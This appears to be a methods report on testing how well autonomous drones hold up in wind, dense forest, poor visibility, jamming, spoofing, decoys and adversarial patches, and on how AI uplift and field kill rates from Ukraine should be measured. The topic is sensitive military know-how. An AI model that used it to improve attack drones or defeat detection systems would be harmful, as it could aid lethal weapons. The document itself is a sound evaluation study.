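Three projects made difficult flying conditions a prominent research subject in the early 2020s. In 2021, a team flew a drone at high speed through forests and ruins using software trained only in simulation. Neural-Fly (2022) adapted quickly to changing wind and kept a drone in position in a wind tunnel. Swift (2023) beat professional human pilots in drone races. Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GustPilot* that racing research mostly left out wind. Since the three early projects, researchers have begun to combine several difficulties in one test and to repeat flights often enough to calculate a success rate.

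Habel and colleagues flew a 50-gram drone through a course of gates ten times in each of four set-ups. They compared two controllers, which are programs that turn a desired speed and direction into motor commands. Both controllers ran on the same drone, with route-planning software designed and trained in the same way.

| Set-up | Flights completed with the new controller | Flights completed with the drone's default controller |
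|---|---|---|
| No wind, six gates | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Four fixed fans, six gates | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One fan following the drone, four gates | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| One fan following the drone, four gates, one of them moving | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In still air, ten flights are not enough to tell the two controllers apart. In wind from four fans, one controller completed every flight and the other completed none. A study that tested only in still air would have missed this difference.

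These set-ups do not give a curve of performance against wind severity, because the number of gates and the wind pattern changed together. In the set-ups with one fan, a person carried it by hand, so the two controllers did not face equal wind. When all the gates stood still, the new controller faced a measured airspeed of 3.5 m/s, with the fan as close as 45 centimetres, while the default controller faced 1.67 m/s, with the fan no closer than 98 centimetres. The default controller failed more often in what seems to have been weaker wind, so the score of 10 to 6 probably understates the difference.

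The experiment also tests only part of what a drone needs outdoors. Cameras around the room tracked the drone's position, and an external computer planned its route. A drone that has to find its own position with an onboard camera could do worse, because wind shakes the camera. Habel and colleagues add that a larger drone would need new tuning and new tests.

Slowing down can make a drone look more robust than it is. After the default controller failed every flight with the moving gate, Habel and colleagues tried it again with the speed commands reduced by 35 per cent. They treated this run as a diagnostic and excluded it from the comparison. An uplift study should report speed alongside success, because one team's drone may succeed in wind only by flying very slowly.

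### When conditions combine

Testers who change one condition at a time cannot detect interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on another. Suppose a drone succeeds on 95 per cent of flights in calm daylight, 90 per cent in wind and 90 per cent in dim light. If the two effects added, it would succeed on about 85 per cent of flights in wind and dim light together. But the true figure might be 40 per cent, because a camera needs a longer exposure in dim light, and the picture blurs if wind shakes the camera during the exposure.

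Obstacles also change the wind around them. For *WESPR* (2026), researchers placed fans among styrofoam boxes, which blocked the wind in some places and funnelled it in others. They arranged the course so that the shortest route led through stronger or more turbulent wind. A gap between boxes that is easy to fly through in still air may be the hardest part of such a course when the fans are on.

*Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of an interaction. A drone with a laser scanner flew a 60-metre route through two spruce forests in Helsinki at target speeds of 1 and 2 m/s. The medium forest had about 1,040 trees per hectare and the difficult one about 2,220. With the final version of the software, the drone made 15 flights for each combination of forest and speed.

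| | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Medium forest | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Difficult forest | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Only 5 of 15 fast flights in the difficult forest succeeded, although neither doubling the speed nor roughly doubling the density of trees had reduced the number of successes on its own, compared with slow flights in the medium forest. A tester who changed one condition at a time would have expected at least 80 per cent of the fast flights in the difficult forest to succeed. Chance could easily explain the difference between 12 and 15 successes in the other conditions, but not the fall from 15 to 5. Karhunen and colleagues explain that trees in a dense forest hide other obstacles until the drone is very close, and a faster drone has less time to react.

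Dead leaves probably account for part of the fall in success rate. The propellers blew leaves up around the drone, and the software treated the cloud as an obstacle. In the difficult forest, the leaves were moist during the slow flights but dry during the fast ones, when they flew up often and caused five of the ten failures. If we exclude the flights that failed because of leaves, the four results become 12 of 12, 12 of 13, 15 of 15 and 5 of 10. The combination of high speed and dense forest still has by far the lowest success rate. This correction is rough, though, because some of the flights that leaves ended might have hit a tree later.

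In the difficult forest, the goal often lay inside an obstacle, so the researchers counted a flight as successful if the drone came close and then found that it could not reach the goal. Ten of the 15 slow flights there ended this way, and the other five ended near a substitute goal that the software had chosen. This rule is sensible for a drone that maps trees. If the researchers had required the drone to reach the original goal, its success rate there would have been zero, mostly because of where they had put the goal.

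In *GO-Flock* (2025), nine drones succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in simulated forests at both 1 and 2 m/s. Speed made no difference in Helsinki's medium forest either. However, someone with only the simulation results might conclude that 2 m/s is safe in any forest.

Testing every combination of conditions soon takes too many flights. Four conditions with three levels each give 81 combinations, or 810 flights at ten per combination. With only two levels, mild and harsh, there are 16 combinations, and a standard design called a half fraction uses eight of them. Testers can use those eight to estimate the average effect of each condition and detect that some conditions interact, but they can't always tell which pair is responsible. Testers who need only the weighted average can instead fly at randomly chosen times and places of the kind they care about. Each combination then occurs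 about as often as it would in real use, but a rare and dangerous one may not occur at all.

Karhunen and colleagues reviewed ten earlier studies with real flights in forests. Only four gave a success rate, only four gave a figure for tree density, and four relied on a single forest flight. One team had reported more than ten successful flights at target speeds of up to 6 m/s in what looked like a sparse forest, but did not say whether any flights had failed. Karhunen and colleagues built the first version of their system on that team's published software. It failed all three flights at 2 m/s in the medium-density forest, and they stopped the test to protect the drone.

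Both results can be true because the forests were different. The earlier flights showed that the software could work among widely spaced trees, but not how quickly its success rate would fall as the trees got closer together. Another team in the review completed all eight of its flights, at actual speeds of 5 to 12.5 m/s, but mostly over open ground and between widely spaced trees.

Because the researchers stopped after three crashes, the severity curve has a gap. Three failures in three flights are compatible with a success rate of up to about 56 per cent, although the researchers had good reason to expect more crashes. Testers should mark such a level as barely tested instead of entering a zero. They will face this problem often, since the harshest conditions destroy the most drones.

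Even a proper success rate is hard to compare without a shared scale of difficulty. In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025), a drone completed 12 of 15 flights at 1 m/s in a forest labelled "Very Difficult". The labels alone don't show whether this drone is better or worse than the one that completed 15 of 15 in Helsinki's difficult forest. Counts of trees and low branches would help more.

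### Poor visibility and harder searches

Most research on how AI models cope with poor visibility uses simulators or still pictures. *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models, which interpret pictures as well as text, could steer a simulated drone to find a target such as a car or a fire. A search succeeds if the model reports finding the target while the target is in view and no more than 10 metres below the drone.

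In the easier setting, the object is in the camera's view from the start, and the drone starts 30 to 100 metres up. In the harder setting, the drone starts at 100 to 125 metres, buildings may hide the object, and the light varies with the time of day. People tried both settings in a simulated city, using the same commands as the models.

| | Easier setting, city | Harder setting, city | Share of successes lost |
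|---|---|---|---|
| People without training | 66.7% | 60.8% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.5% | 6.0% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 6.5% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 33.5% | 3.5% | 90% |

Pardyl and colleagues report that success rates fell by about 9 per cent for people and 90 per cent for models, relative to their rates in the easier setting. In absolute terms, people lost 6 percentage points, which could be chance because they made only 51 attempts in the harder setting. The three models lost between 24 and 36 points. People succeeded 1.6 times as often as the best model in the easier setting and more than nine times as often in the harder one. Testing only in the easier setting would therefore have greatly underestimated the gap in the harder one.

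The harder setting changes several things at once, so we can't tell from these results how much of the loss came from poor visibility. Pardyl and colleagues attribute the loss to poor searching instead. People tended to follow the streets, while the models mostly sent the drone in random directions. Researchers would have to vary the light and the hiding places separately, and then together, to find out which explanation is right.

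Progress in easy conditions can be a poor guide to progress in hard ones, as an attempt to train a small model for the task shows. After extra training on simulated forests, the model's success rate in the easier setting rose from 6 to 57 per cent in the forest and from 1.5 to more than 20 per cent in the city. In the harder setting it stayed at zero, which an uplift study that measured only the easier setting would have missed.

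FlySearch tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so today's models may do much better. A more recent test, *AeroGround* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures something different but also found a large gap between models and people. It asked 16 models questions that required them to combine views from drones and from the ground. The best model averaged 54.4 per cent and people averaged 93.3 per cent. However, these overall scores don't show whether the models' performance still collapses when conditions get worse.

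*AirCopBench* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models answer questions about poor-quality drone images. The researchers collected 2,920 sets of images, each taken at the same moment by a group of two to six drones, and wrote more than 14,600 multiple-choice questions about them. The images suffer from problems such as shadow, blur, poor light, distance and objects that block the view. In some, the researchers added random noise or covered part of the picture to imitate a damaged sensor. The best of 40 models answered 59.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 78.3 per cent for people. The paper reports this gap of 19 percentage points as 24 per cent, which is relative to the human score.

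These scores show how well models interpret degraded images, but not how much the degradation lowers their scores. Zha and colleagues report scores by type of question, not by severity of degradation, and their main results include no comparison with clear images. A model that scores 59 per cent here might score 90 per cent on clear images, or it might score 59 per cent on those too because the questions are hard for it. Measuring robustness would require asking the same questions about clear, slightly degraded and badly degraded versions of the same scene.

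Guessing would complicate even that comparison, because random answers score about 23 per cent on this test. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on clear pictures and 50 per cent on bad ones. It seems to keep 50/80, or 63 per cent, of its ability. Subtracting 23 points from both scores lowers that to 27/57, or 47 per cent. A drone in flight is much less likely to succeed by guessing, so the corrected figure is probably the better guide.

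When asked whether a picture was good enough for a task such as detecting objects, people were right 91 per cent of the time and the best overall model 57 per cent. A drone that flies by itself needs to recognise when it can't see properly, so that it can stop or turn back rather than risk flying into a wall or following the wrong person. Robustness tests should therefore record safe aborts separately from crashes.

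Tests of off-the-shelf models may also understate the performance a determined user could get. Zha and colleagues trained a small model on questions of this kind, and its overall score rose from 47.3 to 74.3 per cent, close to the human result.

### How much of the robustness comes from AI?

A heavy drone with a mature open-source autopilot can hold its position in a moderate wind, whoever wrote the program that tells it where to go. If the AI arm of a study used such drones and the control arm used lighter ones, the AI arm would do better in wind even if the AI contributed nothing. Both arms therefore need the same drone, autopilot and batteries.

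Sharing equipment makes the arms comparable, but the equipment may still account for most of the success in both. To measure its contribution, researchers can write the simplest program that does the task with the unmodified autopilot and fly it at every severity level. The resulting severity curve is the floor against which both arms are compared. Suppose this program succeeds 95, 85, 55 and 15 per cent of the time at the four wind speeds in the earlier example, for a weighted average of 76 per cent. If the AI arm's builds perform like build A and the control arm's like build B, the arms differ by 18.5 percentage points, but the AI arm is only 3 points above the floor.

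In that case, participants in the control arm must have broken something that already worked, perhaps by changing the autopilot's settings. The model would have helped mainly by stopping the AI arm from doing the same. This still counts as uplift, but anyone who read the same advice on a hobbyists' forum would gain just as much. If the AI arm had scored 90 per cent, well above the floor, its advantage would be much harder to copy.

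In the GustPilot tests, replacing the controller raised the number of completed flights among four fans from none to ten. A team that happened to install a better existing controller would beat a team that didn't, almost regardless of what an AI model wrote for either of them. *RAPTOR* describes a single controller that can fly many different drones, including six models at the same time. If both arms of a study can download such a controller, neither has to write software to cope with wind, and the study would find little uplift from AI in wind.

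The Helsinki flights separate software from hardware more cleanly, since the old and new software flew on the same drone. In the difficult forest at 1 m/s, successes rose from 6 to 15 out of 15, so better software can make a large difference without any change to the drone. But Karhunen and colleagues didn't compare people working with and without an AI model, and neither did the other experiments with real flights in wind and forests. These experiments show how much robustness can be gained, but not how much of that gain AI would help people achieve. Tests of AI models alone are still mild by comparison. For instance, Holder's DroneBench requires a simulated controller to cope with a drone whose mass differs from the expected value by up to 10 per cent.

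Hardware also limits performance, because above some wind speed a light drone's motors are too weak to hold it in place, whatever program it runs. Both study arms will score close to zero there, so those scores don't measure how much the model helps. Researchers could roughly estimate that limit by flying an experienced engineer's program on the same drone.

A study could measure AI's contribution more directly by giving every team the same drone, the same working program and the same records of its failures in wind. After a fixed number of hours, testers would freeze each team's software and fly it at every wind level. Any improvement over the original program's results at those levels would come from the team's own work, and the uplift would be the difference in improvement between teams with AI and teams without it.

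## Performance against jamming and decoys

An opponent who sees a drone succeed will try something else, and one who finds a countermeasure that works will use it again. Weather doesn't respond to the drone in this way, so testers can estimate how often strong wind occurs and weight their results accordingly. They can't do the same for countermeasures, because the opponent chooses which ones to use and how often. A score against an opponent therefore holds only for the countermeasures tested.

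The opponent's choice can reverse a comparison between two builds, as in this hypothetical example.

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A succeeds | 90% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 20% |
| Build B succeeds | 60% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

Build A is better against an opponent who picks a countermeasure at random, while build B is better against one who knows that the third works best. Most opponents probably fall between these two, because they don't know the drone's weaknesses or lack the means to exploit them. An untested fourth countermeasure might defeat both builds.

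Jamming drowns out radio signals, such as the link to a pilot or those from GPS and other navigation satellites. Spoofing imitates the satellites' signals so that the drone's receiver calculates a false position. Decoys and camouflage mislead the software that interprets the drone's camera images.

### Retained performance

Retained performance is the success rate under interference divided by the success rate without it. A build that succeeds on 18 of 20 sorties normally and on 9 of 20 under interference retains 50 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 30 to 83 per cent, because both success rates are uncertain. For a user who expects this kind of interference, the ratio can serve as *k* in the formula for harm potential.

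The share of performance that software retains under attack can rise just because its performance without the attack has fallen. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how adversarial patterns affect software that finds cars in aerial pictures. They used mean average precision, a score that falls when the software misses cars or reports cars that aren't there. On ordinary images, one pattern lowered the score from 56 to 6 per cent, so the software retained 11 per cent of its performance. On images with artificial rain, fog and similar effects, the same pattern lowered it from 34 to 7 per cent, so the software retained 21 per cent. Retained performance almost doubled, mainly because the weather effects had already lowered the score without the pattern.

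The ratio can also hide uplift. If jamming cuts the AI arm's success rate from 80 to 40 per cent and the control arm's from 40 to 20 per cent, both arms retain half their performance. The AI arm still succeeds twice as often, but the uplift has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20. Researchers should publish each arm's success rates with and without jamming next to the ratio.

Success must mean completing the task, because a drone can survive interference without doing so. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), small drones that lose satellite positioning typically hover, try to return home or make an emergency landing. A drone that normally completes its task on 16 of 20 flights might, under jamming, complete it on 4, land safely on 12 and crash on 4. It would have retained 25 per cent of its normal performance, but its maker could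 truthfully claim that it survived 80 per cent of the flights.

Testers also need to check which trials belong in the denominator. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports that a jammer disconnected a drone in 95 per cent of 20 trials. In the one exception, the jammer was off to check for false alarms, so the success rate should be 19 of 19, or 18 of 19 if one "partial response" counts as a failure. The drone was on the ground in three of the four trials that the paper lists individually, so the result is weak evidence about drones in flight. An autonomous drone might also continue its mission after losing contact with its pilot.

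### Decoys and false selections

The false-selection rate is the share of a drone's selections that are wrong. It depends on the software and on how many wrong things there are to select.

Suppose 5 real objects stand among 20 decoys. A recogniser, the software that classifies each object, accepts 90 per cent of the real objects and 20 per cent of the decoys. On average it selects 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 real objects and 20 × 0.2 = 4 decoys. Its false-selection rate, the share of its selections that are decoys, is therefore 4 ÷ 8.5, or 47 per cent. The next table shows the same recogniser's results with different numbers of decoys.

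| Decoys among 5 real objects | Decoys selected | Selections that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy of a program that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 82% | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 69% | 83% | 67% |
| 20 | 4 | 53% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 10 | 31% | 81% | 91% |
| 100 | 20 | 18% | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy is the share of all objects, selected or not, that the recogniser classifies correctly. On a balanced test set, which has as many real objects as decoys (as in the first row), the recogniser looks good by either measure. With 100 decoys, its accuracy is less than 5 percentage points lower, but more than four out of five selections are wrong. A program that never selects anything would have a higher accuracy on that set.

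Only the base rate, the share of real objects among everything the recogniser sees, differs between the rows. An opponent can lower it by adding decoys, but it can also be low without an opponent. If a program recognises the right person 90 per cent of the time and mistakes 1 per cent of other people for her, about 90 per cent of its selections would be right in an office with ten colleagues. In a crowd of 1,000 strangers, it would select about ten of them, and only 8 per cent of its selections would be right. Results from an office test like Andon Labs' therefore don't carry over to a busy street.

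With 20 decoys present, the recogniser could accept at most 2.5 per cent of them if 90 per cent of its selections are to be right. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to reject 119 different decoys without a mistake, according to the zero-failure formula. With 100 decoys present, the limit would be 0.5 per cent and the test would need 598 different decoys. Copies of one design don't count separately, because the recogniser may accept all of them or none. If it has a 20 per cent chance of accepting a design, 20 copies produce four false selections on average, but a single test will probably produce close to 0 or 20.

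A recogniser can achieve a low false-selection rate by selecting very few objects. Among five real objects and 20 decoys, a recogniser set to accept only 60 per cent of real objects and 2 per cent of decoys would select, on average, 3 real objects and 0.4 decoys. About 88 per cent of its selections would be right, but it would miss two real objects. Testers should therefore also report the share of real objects found.

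A false selection can waste a sortie on a decoy or kill a bystander. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its operators fired, killing both of the jet's crew. The formula for harm potential counts only successful sorties, so it leaves out such deaths and could make a drone with an unreliable recogniser look less dangerous than it is.

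### Adversarial patterns

An adversarial pattern is an image computed to make recognition software fail. Anything placed on or near a car can hide part of it or change its outline, so a fair test needs a control object of the same size. Woo and Lee used random patterns as controls. On ordinary images, the computed patterns lowered the score from 56 per cent to between 4 and 11 per cent, while the random patterns lowered it to between 20 and 40 per cent.

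Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed patterns. Measured by mean average precision, this is true of only one of the three layouts they tried. In the other two, random patterns produced more than half of the loss. Their claim is better supported for the software's confidence that it sees a car, which the random patterns reduced much less.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measures how often printable patterns in simulated aerial images make a detector lose a vehicle that it had found without them. It subtracts from every result the effect of a control, an ordinary decal of the same size. One detector lost 5.3 per cent of vehicles with a computed pattern and 4.9 per cent with the ordinary decal, so a study without the control would have wrongly attributed most of the loss to the computed pattern.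 The control accounted for more than half of the losses in three of the four detectors.

The effect also varied widely between programs. Among six programs that label each pixel of an image, the same pattern raised the failure rate by almost 60 percentage points in one and by less than 2 in another. A result for one program is therefore a poor guide to others. Woo and Lee tested only one detector, whereas *VFACamou* (2026) reports that a wearable camouflage pattern worked against eight.

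The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. Shrestha and colleagues compared patterns on the same 24 images. A printable pattern designed for all vehicles succeeded on 42 per cent of them, and one that did not have to be printable succeeded on 58 per cent. Patterns computed separately for each image succeeded on all 24. An attacker could not use these in practice without knowing the exact image in advance, and the researchers treat the result as an upper limit. The same recogniser could appear to fail about half the time or every time, depending on what the testers assume about the attacker.

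A weak attack can make software look robust. In one test by Shrestha and colleagues, a pattern succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, against 0.3 per cent for the control, because the attack's optimisation had gone wrong. After the researchers fixed it, a new pattern succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time. Teams may be less likely to check an attack that fails than one that works suspiciously well.

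Evidence from printed patterns is thinner. Woo and Lee filmed three cars from the air and collected 7,351 video frames. At 25 frames per second, that is about five minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the sample is closer to three cars than to 7,351 separate images. With printed patterns on or around the cars, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. This fall matters only if it takes confidence below the level at which the detector reports a car. The layout that was most effective in computer tests was not the most effective outdoors.

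Shrestha and colleagues stuck their printed pattern on two model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. The pattern succeeded in none of 21 comparable pairs of photographs, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at 13.3 per cent. This doesn't contradict the 12.1 per cent success rate in simulation. The limit assumes that the 21 pairs are independent, but they came from only seven poses. Counting each pose once raises the limit to about 35 per cent.

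None of these experiments tested a drone that acts on what its software recognises. A drone searching for a car may need to spot it in only one of several hundred frames, whereas a drone following the car could lose it after a second or two of missed frames. The same failure rate per frame could therefore barely affect the search but ruin the pursuit. Researchers would have to fly and score complete missions to measure the effect.

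### Two well-known anecdotes

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising targets. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25 per cent of the time with the second sensor, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

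A drone that acted whenever this program was at least 80 per cent confident would have acted nearly every time and been wrong about three times out of four. But the story comes from an official's remark that didn't include the number of trials. It is also unclear whether "right" refers to the program's selections or to the missiles it should have found. If it refers to selections, a change in how common missiles were could explain part of the fall.

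No opponent took part in the test, so it only shows how the program performed under changed conditions. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described only a different sensor, angle and number of missiles.

The other anecdote does involve an opponent. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells it from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a system to detect people. According to Futurism's *Marines evaded military robot hiding inside cardboard box*, eight US Marines spent six days helping to train it. They then tried to reach it unnoticed, and it detected none of them. Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one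 dressed as a tree.

The Marines' eight successes don't count as eight independent trials, because the Marines planned together and some shared a method. If the trials had been independent, they would have been good evidence that the detection rate was below about 31 per cent. Calculating retained performance would also require the system's detection rate for people who simply walked up to it. Still, the story shows that people who knew the system well could defeat it within a day, which a test with ordinary pedestrians would not have revealed.

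### Test teams with a budget

An experiment can keep the Marines' inventiveness and add the missing measurements. Researchers appoint a test team to defeat the drone and set the team's budget in advance, including people, hours, money, equipment and rounds. They also specify what the team may know, such as whether it can read the drone's code or only watch it fly.

A hypothetical build completes 85 per cent of its sorties when there is no interference. A three-person test team has four days to look for countermeasures, and at the end of each day it flies the build against the best one found so far.

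| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Retained performance | 82% | 53% | 35% | 35% |

If the study had ended after the first day, the build would have appeared robust. The unchanged result on the fourth day suggests the team had run out of ideas, but a larger team or one with different skills might have found more. The result is best reported with the team's working time, as 35 per cent retained after 12 person-days.

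Picking the countermeasure against which the drone scored lowest exaggerates that countermeasure's effect. If a drone succeeds on 80 per cent of sorties whatever the team does, and the team tries ten useless countermeasures on five sorties each, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one will seem to cut the success rate to 40 per cent or less. Testers should therefore choose the countermeasure in one set of flights and measure its effect in another.

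A test team also gets better with practice, which can bias an uplift study. If the team attacks the control arm's builds first, the AI arm's builds will face a more experienced opponent. Researchers can randomize the order of the builds and hide which arm each came from. They can also test every build against the same fixed list of countermeasures, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out how an opponent would adapt. With a limited budget, it makes sense to use the fixed list for all builds and a test team for a few from each arm.

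Both the builders and the test team can adapt, so researchers might let the builders change their software between rounds. The study would then measure how many hours each group needs to regain its earlier success rate. AI could help more with this than with the first build, since the builders would be working under time pressure. If the test team also uses an AI model, that may cancel out some of the builders' advantage, so the registered plan should state who has access to which model. These effects are guesses, because none of the experiments described in this section compared builders with and without AI.

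### Open trials of satellite navigation

The largest public trials take place every September on the Norwegian island of Andøya. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the Norwegian agencies that organise the trials, describes how the agencies broadcast interference while participants observe their own equipment. The agencies publish a catalogue of tests beforehand and a log of the transmissions afterwards. Participants can face the same interference again the next year or propose a new test. The 2025 event had 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*.

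These trials are a good basis for measurement, but they don't produce a ranking. The organisers don't collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their own findings. In 2022, some defence companies could not share their findings. Companies that did well have more reason to publish, so the public results are probably better than the average.

For example, Defense Advancement's *UAV flight control demonstrates resilience under electronic warfare at Jammertest 2025* reports one maker's claim that its drone continued its mission "in every scenario", but this doesn't tell readers how many flights were tested. Defense Advancement's *Septentrio details validation of GNSS receiver resilience at Jammertest 2024* reports that Septentrio's receivers had a position available for 99.5 per cent of a day of jamming tests. Over eight hours, the remaining 0.5 per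 cent is 2.4 minutes. A drone could easily cope with gaps of a second or two, but a single gap of 2.4 minutes might end its mission.

Availability can also be misleading, because a receiver may report a wrong position. The Norwegian Communications Authority's *Jammertest 2022* (2023) describes receivers that kept reporting a position under jamming, with errors of up to tens of kilometres. Some recovered almost immediately after the interference stopped, others took minutes, and some needed a restart. Protection that worked at first sometimes failed later in the attack. A test that lasts only a few minutes, or ends when the transmitter is switched off, would miss these failures. Testers should therefore record position error as well as availability, and keep measuring after the interference ends.

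Testers also need to measure how much interference reaches the drone, just as they need to measure wind. In *GNSS jammer localization and identification with airborne commercial GNSS receivers* (2025), researchers flew a drone at Jammertest to measure how large an area the jamming affected.

Results also become outdated when a manufacturer changes its software. In *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022), a consumer drone ignored false satellite signals that its own controller accepted. The researchers assumed that a recent update had protected the drone, but they could not inspect its software. Another manufacturer told the Norwegian Communications Authority that tests in 2022 had led to new software for its drone, so those results no longer described the product.

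Open-air jamming tests are rare because most countries allow jamming only in special circumstances. The organisers of Jammertest, one such test, estimate that participants spend 40 to 60 euros for every euro the event costs to run.

Simulated interference can replace some of these tests. *A real/fast-time simulator for impact assessment of spoofing & jamming attacks* (2024) added simulated jamming and spoofing to the navigation data on board a small aircraft in flight, without transmitting anything. This shows how far the calculated position would drift from the true one. But the equipment under test did not steer the aircraft, so the flights could not show whether the errors would have caused a crash or ended a mission.

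Simulation works best for comparing builds under identical conditions. Testers could cut off position data to every build's software for the same 30 seconds of a sortie and count how many sorties each build still completes. That would be enough to compare how well the two arms' software copes with losing position data, but it would not show how a particular receiver behaves under real jamming or what an inventive opponent would try next.

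## What field records say about test scores

A test score is a good surrogate for field performance if drones that score well also do well in use. The war in Ukraine is the obvious place to check, because both sides fly huge numbers of small attack drones, some with software that takes over from the pilot at the end of the flight. But armies and manufacturers collect figures for their own purposes, and a success rate from the front is comparable with one from a test only if both count attempts the same way.

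### Launched, arrived, hit, had an effect

Suppose a unit receives 100 drones and keeps a complete record of what happens to them.

| Stage | Drones | Share of those issued | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 100 | 100% | |
| Launched | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Reached the area | 60 | 60% | 67% |
| Hit something | 36 | 36% | 60% |
| Had the intended effect | 18 | 18% | 50% |

The hit rate is 36 per cent of the drones issued, 40 per cent of those launched and 60 per cent of those that reached the area. Two reports that give success rates of 60 and 18 per cent may therefore describe the same drones. The formula for harm potential starts from planned sorties, so the 18 per cent figure is the closest to it. A test that begins with the drone hovering in sight of its target measures only the step in which 36 of the 60 drones that reached the area hit their targets.

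The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a warehouse attack whose success rate depends on what is counted. After Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones, the Ukrainians sent a Bumblebee, which can finish an attack without its pilot. It lost contact on the way down but continued and hit an outside wall. The success rate was one out of three for all drones, but one out of one for targets and for Bumblebees. Nobody knew whether the explosion had hurt anyone, although the pilot expected the Russians to move.

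When a drone loses contact, its crew often can't find out what it did unless another camera was filming. If a unit launches 100 drones, sees 40 hit and 30 miss, and loses track of the other 30, the hit rate could be from 40 to 70 per cent. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 57 per cent, which is right only if those drones hit at the same rate as the others. The problem is worse for autonomous drones, because they are built to keep going after losing contact.

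Some widely quoted figures estimate the share of casualties caused by drones, which indicates how important drones are but not how often they succeed. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) puts the share of the war's casualties at roughly 75 per cent. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), Senator Jack Reed puts it at more than half. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, told the same hearing that Ukraine had built about 4.4 million small drones the year before. If 5 per cent of them had hit something, there would have been 220,000 hits, the same number as from a tenth as many drones with a hit rate of 50 per cent.

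### Biases in field data

Strike videos are a poor sample of attacks because people mostly publish successes. If a unit makes 50 attacks, hits with 10, and posts nine hits and one miss, viewers will see a success rate of 90 per cent when the actual rate is 20 per cent.

Manufacturers' figures have a similar weakness. The Bumblebee's maker reported in a pamphlet, cited by The New York Times, that the drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. Pilots said they had flown thousands more since. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes an add-on module for automated attacks, had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of the year, and its noticeboard listed early hits on trucks, artillery and a tank. These numbers show that soldiers use the products but not how often the products work, because none of these sources counts both flights and hits.

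Differences in skill between units can make new drones look more accurate than old ones when they aren't. In this hypothetical example, a skilled unit hits its target with half its drones and an ordinary unit with a fifth, whichever type they fly, but the skilled unit gets most of the new ones.

| | Skilled unit | Ordinary unit | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with automated guidance | 40 hits from 80 | 4 hits from 20 | 44% |
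| Drones without it | 10 hits from 20 | 16 hits from 80 | 26% |

The new drones seem to be 18 percentage points better, even though they make no difference within either unit. Real field records could have the same bias, since the crew that flew the Bumblebee at the warehouse belonged to one of Ukraine's most sophisticated brigades. They could also have the opposite bias. That crew got the job after two ordinary drones had failed, and if a unit saves its best drones for the hardest targets, those drones will look worse than they are.

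Field rates also go out of date. NORDA's co-founder began working on automated guidance after pilots reported that attack drones were succeeding less often as defences improved. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* mentions a cycle of about 45 days in which experience at the front changes what drones need to do, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the hearing that Ukrainians had spoken of two weeks. A hit rate from six months ago may therefore describe drones and defences that have changed several times since.

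### From a test field to the front

A New York Times reporter watched NORDA test its module on a car driving around farmland in western Ukraine. The driver tried to shake off the drone for half an hour, and the software closed in on the car every time the pilot handed over control. But the car was slow and alone, the flights took place in daylight, and no branches or power lines were in the way. The newspaper calls the exercise simple compared with common wartime conditions.

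A captain who brings new technology into the same sophisticated brigade, and other technicians who work with such weapons, were much less positive. They described AI-guided drones as brittle, limited in what they can do, and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. They have direct experience, but they gave no counts and were speaking of such drones in general rather than NORDA's module.

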